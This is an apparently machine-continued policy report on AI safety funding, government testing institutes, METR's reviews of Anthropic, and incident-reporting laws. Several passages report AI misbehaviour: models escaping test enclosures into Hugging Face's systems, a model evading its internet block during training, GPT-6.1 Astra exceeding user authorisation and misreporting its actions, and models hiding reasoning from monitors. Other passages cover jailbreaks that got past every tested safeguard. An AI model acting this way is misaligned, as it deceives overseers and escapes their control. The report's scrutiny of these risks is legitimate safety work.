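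More donors are coming, but from the AI companies themselves. Berger cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would give close to $40 billion annually to all causes, not just AI safety. Anthropic had gone public by November, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

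Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of the companies would then depend on their valuations. A fall in AI shares would cut the budgets of the companies' critics, possibly while the companies were cutting their own safety teams. Shareholders may also be reluctant to pay for work that could stop a product. Berger says that Coefficient is not the "Anthropic Foundation" and that its donors at Anthropic are a collection of individuals. That answers the charge of company control but not the concern about share prices. Multi-year grants would soften the effect of a crash, and government funding would not fall with share prices in the same way.

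### The safetywashing criticism

Some research funded as safety work may simply measure how capable a model is. Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, made this criticism in a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*. They ran dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted average of its results that best captured the differences between models. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

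A small example shows the calculation. Rank 5 is the best.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test X | Rank on safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For test X the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For test Y they add up to 14, so the correlation is 0.3. A company could raise its score on test X just by building a bigger model, and present the result as progress on safety.

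Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Tests of social bias and of whether models tell users what they want to hear had weak or negative correlations. They concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability doesn't solve, and that anyone who publishes a safety test should report its correlation with capability.

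One reply is that a property can be worth having even if it improves as models become more capable. For example, a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. Ren and colleagues could accept this, since their point is about how to spend scarce safety funding. If a property will improve anyway, a charity gains little by paying to improve it.

A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a safety test is good, since a test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation may not mean that the test measures capability, because the richest companies tend to train the most capable models and also spend the most on making them behave.

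The method also can't test the more serious charge, that safety research itself speeds up AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. Researchers developed RLHF partly as alignment work, and it then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, argued in 2023 that it had little effect on the pace of AI because others would soon have done the same, and that harder alignment research needed this step. His critics answer that ChatGPT's success brought in enormous investment. Nobody can observe what would have happened without RLHF, but a funder can at least ask applicants who else would want their result and why.

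The test of false reports meets these standards fairly well. Since honesty did not improve with capability in MASK, bigger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But a company that reduced false reports would have a more useful product, so it might pay for some of the work itself.

### Research money when regulation is blocked

Philip Fox, a researcher at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, argued in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (March 2025) that research money is the right request when politicians won't regulate. In his view, the public was paying little attention to AI risk, so politicians had little to gain from costly rules. Funding alignment research, by contrast, costs little, needs no mass support and appeals to both parties as a matter of national security. Countries without leading AI companies could contribute too. Even if the research failed,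 governments would learn that a serious effort had not solved the problem.

Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. That now looks low next to Coefficient's spending alone, although Coefficient's figure covers more than alignment. He proposed a Global Alignment Fund and calculated that spending would rise almost tenfold if the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes gave 1% of their public research budgets. That implies nearly $4 billion a year, roughly a hundred times the Alignment Project's first round. Some of the money would probably come out of budgets for other science.

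Fox doesn't address the obvious objection that a government can pay for research instead of regulating. Acid rain is a worrying precedent. In 1980 the US Congress set up a ten-year research programme on it that cost around half a billion dollars. For much of the decade, President Ronald Reagan's administration said it needed more research before it could require power stations to cut their emissions. Congress limited those emissions in 1990, before the programme had published its final assessment.

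The White House plan of July 2025 also fits the objection, since it called for both research on controlling AI and the removal of regulations. But the administration would almost certainly have opposed new rules anyway, so funding the research may not have prevented any. The danger that research funding will replace regulation is greatest when a law has a real chance of passing, as one may in the Congress that meets in January 2027, because undecided members could easily vote for a research budget instead.

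Research can also make regulation easier. Governments could not have designed the cuts in CFCs without funded research in chemistry. A funding law can lower the risk of delay by setting a date and a duty that takes effect if the research finds a stated problem. For example, a programme on deception could have three years to produce an accepted test, after which developers would have to publish their scores. Campaigners who see no chance of regulation lose little by asking only for research funding.

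### Staying in or leaving the AI companies

The companies employ many of the people who could supervise this research, and on 8 October 2026 Bengio asked those people to leave. In an open letter, *Bengio* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He described how he had put off facing the risks of his own research by believing whatever let him carry on with it. He was also recruiting, since he wrote that LawZero and similar groups are short of time and people.

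Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent group that tests AI systems and also investigated the Hugging Face incident. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton says he thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He attributes Anthropic's better record than OpenAI's partly to luck. David Robinson, who had also quit his job leading OpenAI's work on safety transparency, wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error while the stakes called for "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants.

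Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", mainly access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Outsiders can study a model before release only if the company invites them. In September, for example, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in the company's own alignment tests. If everyone who took those tests seriously had left, OpenAI might well have released the model.

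Staff can also put pressure on their employers, as Coxon's colleagues did when they publicly backed his warning. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such objections have achieved a surprising amount for the effort involved, because companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

That fear depends on some people leaving, so Wiblin's argument supports some staff staying and others leaving, rather than everyone staying. It also applies only to staff who object. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and got on with their work, and they put no pressure on anybody. The shares make the argument harder to judge, because a researcher whose savings depend on the company has a reason to find the case for staying convincing.

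Whether a safety researcher should stay at an AI company or leave probably depends on their job. Someone who runs the tests that can delay a release, or who sees incidents that outsiders would never hear about, is hard to replace. Someone whose research would work just as well on openly available models gives up less by leaving, and could train several newcomers in a field short of supervisors. A legal right for outside testers to examine unreleased models would weaken the best reason to stay.

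## Setting up public bodies that test AI systems

Even the British and American government institutes, both founded in early November 2023, can examine an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access. The British institute is now the best funded of its kind in the world. The American one has had roughly the same small budget for three years, and since June 2026 it has not been allowed to publish its assessments.

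### From the warnings of 2023 to Bletchley Park

The British institute grew out of the taskforce that Sunak's government announced in March 2023 and funded with £100 million in April. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Two months earlier he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". By his account, the responsible ministry employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. He reported directly to the prime minister and recruited from universities and companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

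The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should test models before and after release, but companies faced no penalty for refusing. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute the same day, making the taskforce permanent.

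Six months later, 25 prominent scientists, including Hinton, wrote in *Science* that governments had not done enough since the summit, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. They called for expert oversight bodies with far more money.

In February 2025 the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This removed some immediate harms from its remit, but it continued to study loss of control. The institute has now worked under three prime ministers from two parties.

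### Money, people and access

According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, and the institute spends about £66 million a year. At that rate the money would last more than three and a half years, long enough for a researcher to risk leaving a company to work there.

On 24 October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. The promise followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models in testing, and came two days after organisations around the world shut down websites because of flaws that AI had found in the programming language PHP (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same budget set aside £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Unlike the institute, the unit still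 has to recruit its staff.

AI companies and their suppliers did not oppose the increase. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed it in *Budget Bytes* as something it had requested. Industry support should help the institute survive future cuts. Companies may be supportive partly because the institute cannot fine them or block their models.

Hiring on technical merit meant paying more than the civil service usually does. The institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, still well below what AI companies pay. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously worked at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI, so test results can quickly reach someone with the power to act on them.

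Getting access to models took longer. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given the institute a model before release. The institute has since studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Companies have good reasons to cooperate, because they get free testing from specialists, some of whom have knowledge about weapons that a private company cannot legally obtain. Those reasons would be much weaker if a test could stop a profitable release instead of only producing a list of flaws to fix.

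A company can also change the terms of testing. The institute uses AI models to read the long records that other models produce, but OpenAI temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to read the full reasoning of one OpenAI system. The institute said this made its tests less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Models from the same family may share blind spots, so the restriction may have made the review less independent.

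### The American body

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and standards and has no power over companies. Being part of NIST gave the institute scientific credibility without a new law, but it also tied the institute's funding to a modest agency's budget. The institute had $10 million in 2024.

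The 25 scientists compared this $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA inspects factories and decides which drugs may go on sale, so its budget reflects the cost of regulating rather than testing. Nearly half of that budget comes from fees that companies pay, and a legislature could fund AI testing the same way. A budget of $10 million would pay for only about 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

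In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept some excellent staff, including Paul Christiano. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

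The administration has sidelined CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. In May the Commerce Department took details of the testing agreements off its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, days before the government used export controls to block them, but the president's advisers and a few business leaders shaped the decision.

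Transformer also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their new models, and credited CAISI with none. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI does part of its work in classified settings and a company would not list findings from that work.

Some of the testing has moved to the security agencies. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified test of models' hacking abilities and asks developers to volunteer their strongest models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers,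 check the assessments.

Congress has shown more interest in CAISI than the White House has. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill from Obernolte that would put CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House rule bars such a bill from exceeding a spending ceiling, which was $20 million. If the bill does not pass before January, its sponsors will have to start again.

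### What the institutes produce

Much of the work consists of attacking a model before criminals can. According to the UK government, the time British testers needed to find a general way around the safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. Such results can help companies fix their safeguards and help ministers judge how far to trust them.

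Repeated tests also show how quickly AI's abilities are growing. The institute measures the longest hacking tasks that AI can complete alone, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling every five months or less, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Burnham relied on this research when he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point.

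The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of the code behind its tests. Other governments and small research groups can start from these tools instead of building their own.

The international network of institutes helps these methods spread. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They compare methods and run joint exercises, in which several teams test the same model to see whether their results match. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to AISI, in February 2026 it published an account of where its members agree and disagree about evaluation.

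The network has no inspectors or legal powers, and it cannot make members share what companies tell them in confidence. Countries cooperate more closely in pairs. In May 2026 the British institute agreed to share research findings with Australia's, and in June Britain and Germany promised to cooperate, according to AISI. An institute in a country with no leading AI company gains the most from these arrangements, because developers have little reason to offer it an unreleased model.

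### The finding on monitoring

On 2 December 2026 the British institute published a finding that no single company could have produced. Developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, so they use monitors, often other AI models, to read an agent's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable.

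In May the institute had predicted that this would get harder. Its staff then tracked the relevant properties in each new model they tested before release, and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what the reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

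The results come from tests, in some of which the models were told to misbehave, so they show what models can hide rather than how often they try to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also mentions real incidents, including one during the institute's own testing. A body that tests dangerous systems also needs someone to check its precautions.

Much of what the institute knows about the companies still comes from the companies. In a letter to Burnham published on 30 November, its leaders warned that AI could greatly speed up AI research in 2027. A large part of their statistics came from developers' own internal estimates, according to the Russian edition of the business magazine *Inc.*

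### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR, the independent group that Benton joined, has tested how much an outsider can learn from evidence that a company controls. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, points out that the company raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's case rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

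In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the reassurance will not last as models improve.

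The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a reviewer with only a document can find a weak argument and tell the public that something unfavourable has been left out, but would find it much harder to discover what the company has failed to notice.

Suppose a company's monitors flagged 20 serious violations last year. If they catch 80% of violations, the true number is 25, and if they catch 10%, it is 200. The company can't tell from the log which is right. To estimate that rate, an evaluator who can work inside the company could plant 100 staged violations and count how many the monitors flag. Such checks are needed, since Anthropic disclosed in its own report that it had previously overlooked an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters.

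METR got much deeper access for its next assessment. Over about 11 weeks it analysed internal data and interviewed staff, and it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. But Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the cuts removed information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair safety reason, but it also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company was about to sell shares to the public.

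METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know when they cannot check the evidence behind a finding. It also published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

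METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In October Anthropic went further and offered METR researchers the same access as its employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell is right about the numbers, but the more serious limit is that Anthropic can withdraw this access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

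### Will they last?

A testing body is more likely to survive and stay useful after public attention moves on if it has a statutory mandate, several years of funding, a legal right of access to models, and freedom to publish unwelcome results. The table shows where each body stood in early December 2026.

| | UK institute | US body (CAISI) | International network | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate in statute | No | No, though a House bill would create one | No | No, it is a private non-profit |
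| Money for several years | Yes | No, mostly yearly grants from Congress | No budget of its own | Depends on donors |
| Right of access | No, though a pending bill would give officials one | No | No | No, by invitation |
| Freedom to publish | Partly | No, since June 2026 | Only what members agree on | Partly, subject to redactions |

The British institute fully meets only one of the four conditions but has produced the most. It has depended so far on money and political support that ministers can withdraw. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law to make it an independent body, but two years later it was still part of the science ministry. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, has lasted since 1979 without a statute, but it had the support of insurers and a regulator.

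Its freedom to publish has not been seriously tested either. The December finding was awkward for AI companies, but it suited a prime minister who was calling for international rules. A finding that an AI system in use across the British government was unsafe would be a better test.

A statute alone would not have prevented most of CAISI's problems. The president's staff could still have chosen its head, and $20 million a year would still pay for only a small team. The ban on publishing is the easiest of these problems to prevent by law. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each test within, say, 90 days of a model's release, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The clause would cost almost nothing, and an official would have to break the law to withhold a result.

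## Writing standards and legal duties

Government testers get access to an unreleased AI model only when its developer agrees. A law can require developers to give that access, but someone must first turn the concern behind the law into a rule that engineers can follow and inspectors can check.

The American rule on lead in drinking water shows what a finished rule looks like. It has five parts:

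1. a defined hazard, which is lead that dissolves from pipes into tap water;
2. a threshold that triggers the duty to act, which is more than 10% of tested taps above 15 parts per billion;
3. a test method, which is a one-litre sample of water that has stood in the pipes for at least six hours (running the tap first would lower the reading);
4. a record that someone can inspect, which is the set of results that the water company keeps and sends to the regulator;
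5. a penalty, which is a fine for each day of violation.

There is no agreed test of whether an AI model will escape control. A duty to report incidents can work without such a test, because it needs only a list of events to report and a deadline. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have all adopted such a duty.

### The reporting duty in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that involves the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

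The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
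- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth kind of event, in which a model deceives its developer, arguably applies. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not provoking them to deceive it, but escaping through a software flaw is not clearly deception.

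*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that the bill's sponsors made to satisfy its opponents. They limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped independent audits planned from 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now says the governor should have signed his stronger 2024 bill, which would have required safeguards and a way to shut down a dangerous model.

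In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed the law, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, when the legislature was considering Wiener's earlier bill. OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The Hugging Face intrusion closely fits that description. But monitoring is a separate duty from reporting, and the public part of OpenAI's request that Engadget quotes does not mention a lower reporting threshold.

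### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word but gives developers much less time to report one, 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe it has occurred. The first version set fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut these to $1 million and $3 million. They also removed outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

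New York has prepared better for enforcement. A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the law. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, so it does not depend on a yearly grant from politicians. In November, the attorney general announced a unit for AI cases, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

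The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports based on the type of harm. The shortest is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to another computer. OpenAI would probably have had to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face as a cybersecurity breach. This is arguable because the Act covers models that companies put on the European market, and one of the models involved was only a research prototype.

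Reporting is also less risky for companies in Europe than it might seem. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm doubts this will hold in practice. The Commission published a standard reporting form in November 2025 (MLex, 2025).

| | California | New York | European Union |
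|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Must someone be hurt? | Usually | Usually | No, serious cyber breaches also count |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

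A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, while 3% of its annual revenue is $900 million. The American fines may still matter, because a lawsuit by a state attorney general would embarrass a company with shareholders. But a company that expects to lose a large contract if it files a report has little financial reason to obey.

Signing the European code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. From August 2026 the Commission can demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

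### Who writes standards, and why it takes years

Laws often leave the test method to a standard. Three kinds of organisation write most of the standards that bear on AI.

NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, publishes voluntary guidance. Its staff write the drafts and anyone may comment. More than 240 organisations contributed to its AI Risk Management Framework, which took 18 months to develop and was published in January 2023. The framework advises companies on how to find, measure and manage risks, but sets no minimum standard.

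ISO and IEC are international bodies in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations, such as Britain's BSI. These organisations nominate experts to a joint committee on AI, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. A draft passes through a working group and a committee, and then the member countries vote on it. Two-thirds of the participating members must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. The process usually takes about three years. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. The certificate covers the company's management and does not show that any particular model is safe.

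CEN and CENELEC do the same job for Europe, but their standards carry more legal weight. If the Commission accepts one of their standards and lists it in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for a set of AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

CEN and CENELEC's AI committee works by consensus among national delegations, has to answer every comment on a draft, and relies on people who have other jobs. It also has to write tests for properties, such as robustness, that researchers don't yet know how to measure well. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to shortcuts, including publishing some standards without a final vote.

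Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against lobbying, counted 143 members of this committee in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Companies know the most about their own systems and can afford to send people to years of meetings. They also gain from a standard that matches what they already do.

The EU's code for general-purpose AI models took a little over nine months to write because the Commission gave the drafting to independent experts, including Bengio, and invited around a thousand participants to comment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may influence what other countries expect of developers. The code is meant to serve only until formal standards, which take longer to write, replace it.

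### The delays to the EU's AI Act

Most of the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The rules will apply to these uses from December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2028. The agreement did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

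The main argument for delay was that the standards were not ready. Without them, every company would have to guess what compliance meant and pay lawyers to defend the guess, which would be hardest for small firms. In July 2025, dozens of chief executives had asked for a two-year pause, partly for this reason.

More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the changes. One objection is that company staff make up much of the committee whose lateness justified the delay, so companies have little reason to hurry next time. Another is that each month of delay adds to the number of systems that may never have to comply, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their makers change them significantly.

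The delay is easier to defend for duties that depend on a missing test method than for those that don't, such as keeping logs or naming a person to oversee the system. European lawmakers could have postponed the first group and left the second on schedule. The delay also applies to rules on the immediate harms that the public recognises most easily, while the rules aimed at catastrophe went ahead.

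### Companies' own safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks were the model for much of this legislation. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers state in advance which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published such a policy the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

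SB 53 made this practice compulsory for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it. The law does not set the thresholds, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an internal standard can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour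 than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that developers want a model that persists with hard tasks, but that a more persistent model may also overstep its instructions.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a product launch on the eve of its developer conference. The decision came during a month of intense scrutiny. On 20 September another OpenAI model got around its internet block during training, and the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run after its monitors raised the alarm, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Public attention may have made it easier for the safety team to win the argument, though nobody outside the company can tell. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

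OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, and it did not publish a pass mark. The 2025 version of its framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not for misreporting or exceeding instructions, so California probably could not have fined OpenAI for releasing the model. Even where a threshold exists, its effect depends on the action it triggers. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra when it announced on 3 September that the model had reached "critical", the top level of its cybersecurity scale.

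In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training. Its 2023 policy had promised a pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. Under the replacement policy, according to *Time*, Anthropic would delay development only if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead.

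Kaplan's argument is reasonable, and the new policy added regular public risk reports, including the one METR reviewed in October. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but did not prevent it because the law requires a company to follow only its current framework. Anthropic had warned California's lawmakers in 2025 that, without a law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety programmes.

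### The industry's objections

**Cost.** The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called SB 53's fine of up to $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty, and argued that a company may not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident. The law partly addresses these objections, because the fine depends on the severity of the violation and a developer can amend its report later. Anthropic told lawmakers that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, which suggests that the extra cost is small for them. Required audits would have cost more, but lawmakers in California and New York removed them from their bills.

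**Conflicting state rules.** In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called "50 discordant" state standards, according to Mondaq. A company that operates nationally could face many different laws, but so far New York has copied California's definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both states' deadlines. California's law also lets the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois does differ by requiring audits, but this adds a duty without contradicting the other states' rules. The risk of conflicting rules is a stronger argument for a federal law than for having no state laws until Congress passes one.

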